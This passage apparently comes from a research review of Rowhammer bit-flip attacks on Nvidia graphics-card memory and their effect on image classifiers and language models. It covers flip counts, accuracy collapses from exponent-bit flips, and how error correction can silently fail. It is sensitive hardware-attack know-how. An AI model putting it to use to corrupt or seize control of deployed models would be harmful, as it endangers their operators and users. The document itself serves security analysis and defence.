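The test used at least five times as many flips as the median successful simulation, so it confirms that the normalisation weights are a weak point, but not that 24 flips would be enough in practice. The server's memory was also quite vulnerable, with about 37 flippable bits per million. The paper's simulations of much less vulnerable memory covered only image and audio networks.

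### Eight flips on a graphics card

The flips in the server occurred in main memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested three Nvidia processors: an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, an RTX 3080 in a laptop, and an A100 data-centre processor with HBM. They tested four memory banks on each processor, spending 30 hours on each bank, and found eight flips on the A6000 and none on the other two.

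Six of the eight flips went from 0 to 1. Three of these were in the lowest bit of a byte and three in the second-highest. The two flips from 1 to 0 were in the highest bit and the fifth-lowest.

These positions determined how much damage the flips could do. In a 16-bit weight, the top exponent bit is the second-highest bit of the upper byte, and two of the eight flips landed there. Lin and colleagues tried those two flips, and two that landed in the mantissa, on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. The last column of the table gives the lower of the two mantissa results.

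| Network | Accuracy before | First exponent flip | Second exponent flip | Mantissa flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

These results come from physically flipping bits in networks on the graphics card, and they confirm what Hong and colleagues predicted from software simulations in 2019.

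Each figure is the worst of 50 attempts. For each attempt, the researchers moved the network so that the flippable cell held a different weight. Most of the attempts were unnecessary, since with the first exponent flip the average relative accuracy drop was 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight.

Luck played a part too. If six cells that flip from 0 to 1 are spread evenly over the bit positions, the chance that at least one falls on a top exponent bit is

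1 − (15/16)^6 = 32%

for 16-bit weights and 17% for 32-bit ones. None of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did little harm to 32-bit networks. Lin and colleagues expected that searching more of the memory would turn up a suitable cell.

The attack also required error correction to be off, which is a common default. The A6000 can store extra check bits with its data and use them to repair any single wrong bit. All eight flips were in different rows, so the card would have corrected every one. Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence. Turning it on took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

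### Error correction under heavier attack

Three other attacks on the A6000 in 2026 produced between 18 and 758 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a much more effective way to hammer the same kind of memory. They compared it with their 2025 method on four banks of each of four cards, with error correction off. The last column is calculated from their figures.

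| Card | Flips, 2025 method | Flips, new method | New method, per gigabyte | New method, per million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 13 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 44 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 8.7 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 8.5 |

By this measure, the A5000 is more vulnerable than the server memory in which Abumandour and colleagues attacked language models. The A6000 had seemed almost immune a year earlier only because the attack was weak. A simulation based on the 2025 flips would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do to this card.

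With so many flips, some also fall close enough together that error correction can fail. The card appears to store eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data, chosen so that any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the original is the only valid combination one bit away, so the card can restore it. After two flips, several valid combinations may be equally close, so the card can only report an error. Three flips can leave the stored bits one bit away from a different valid combination. The card then changes that fourth bit, records a successful correction and continues with wrong data.

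Lin and colleagues could switch on error correction only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one silent error. The flips they had recorded with error correction off would have implied 53 detected errors and no silent ones. They spent longer on each data pattern with error correction on, which may explain the difference.

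A detected error stops every program on this card and forces a reset, and Lin and colleagues could cause about one an hour. They also used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer, but the detected errors worked only when one of the computer's memory protections was off.

They did not test a neural network. The crashes would interrupt any model running on the card but wouldn't make it give wrong answers. After a detected error, programs can use the damaged data for only about ten milliseconds before the card shuts them down. To lower a model's accuracy for longer, an attacker would need silent errors, and the search found only one. If the positions of its four wrong bits were random, the chance that they included the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight would be at most about 23%.

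Taking control of the computer could matter more for neural networks. The attack let the researchers write anywhere in the card's memory, the kind of access Galil and colleagues assume. An attacker with that much access could overwrite the whole model, so the number of flips needed to disable it would hardly matter.

### Which simulated attacks are plausible

With error correction off, the simulated attack best supported by tests on a graphics card is the single exponent flip in a 16-bit image classifier. This evidence does not directly support SBFA, because SBFA's search forbids flips that make a weight enormous. Such flips may also affect a language model differently. When Guo and colleagues removed the limit from the older search, a 32-bit Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights still scored 73% on SST-2 after four flips, and then the program stopped with a numerical error.

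SBFA requires flipping one chosen bit, which OneFlip has shown Rowhammer can do in main memory. On the A6000, the eight flippable cells found in 2025 were unlikely to include one that matched the chosen bit, but the newer results make a match much easier to find. If the card placed data in four-kilobyte pages, as main memory does, each position in a page would have an average of 3.5 flippable cells per gigabyte. Some models also have dozens of harmful bits for an attacker to choose from. A shortage of flips is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss SBFA on these cards, but the attack still needs a physical test.

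The two sign flips and the three flips of *AttentionBreaker* are harder to judge. Flips in separate pages are much easier to produce than several in the same page, and the two sign flips are at least in different experts. Making a positive weight negative also requires a flip from 0 to 1, but the only flip that *GPUHammer* found in the highest bit of a byte, where a sign bit would be, was from 1 to 0. *GPUThor* does not break down its flips by bit position, but it found tens of thousands, which probably include many of the right kind.

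The attack on normalisation weights has worked in a physical test, but only in a server's main memory. JITterFlip, which changed the code that controls a language model, also used main memory. Neither *GPUHammer* nor *GPUThor* flipped a bit in a language model. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a November study of edge devices, reports that physical faults often matched its simulations, which is evidence that simulation does not always mislead.

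Error correction remains a strong defence against the language-model attacks as published, because they use isolated bit flips that the card would repair. To get past it, an attacker would need to find a group of flips that includes the right bit, goes undetected and does not spoil the attack with its other changes. No test has shown this for a neural network.

The results also cover only one generation of workstation cards. *GPUThor* found no flips on several other Nvidia processors, including the RTX 4090, the L4 and L40, and the A30, which uses HBM. The largest language models mostly run on processors with HBM, so the demonstrated attacks don't yet reach them. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on special test boards, though, and error correction inside the memory of processors such as the A100 may have hidden single flips. Known flips on the A6000 rose from eight to more than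 57,000 in about a year, so finding none on another card is weak evidence that its memory is safe.
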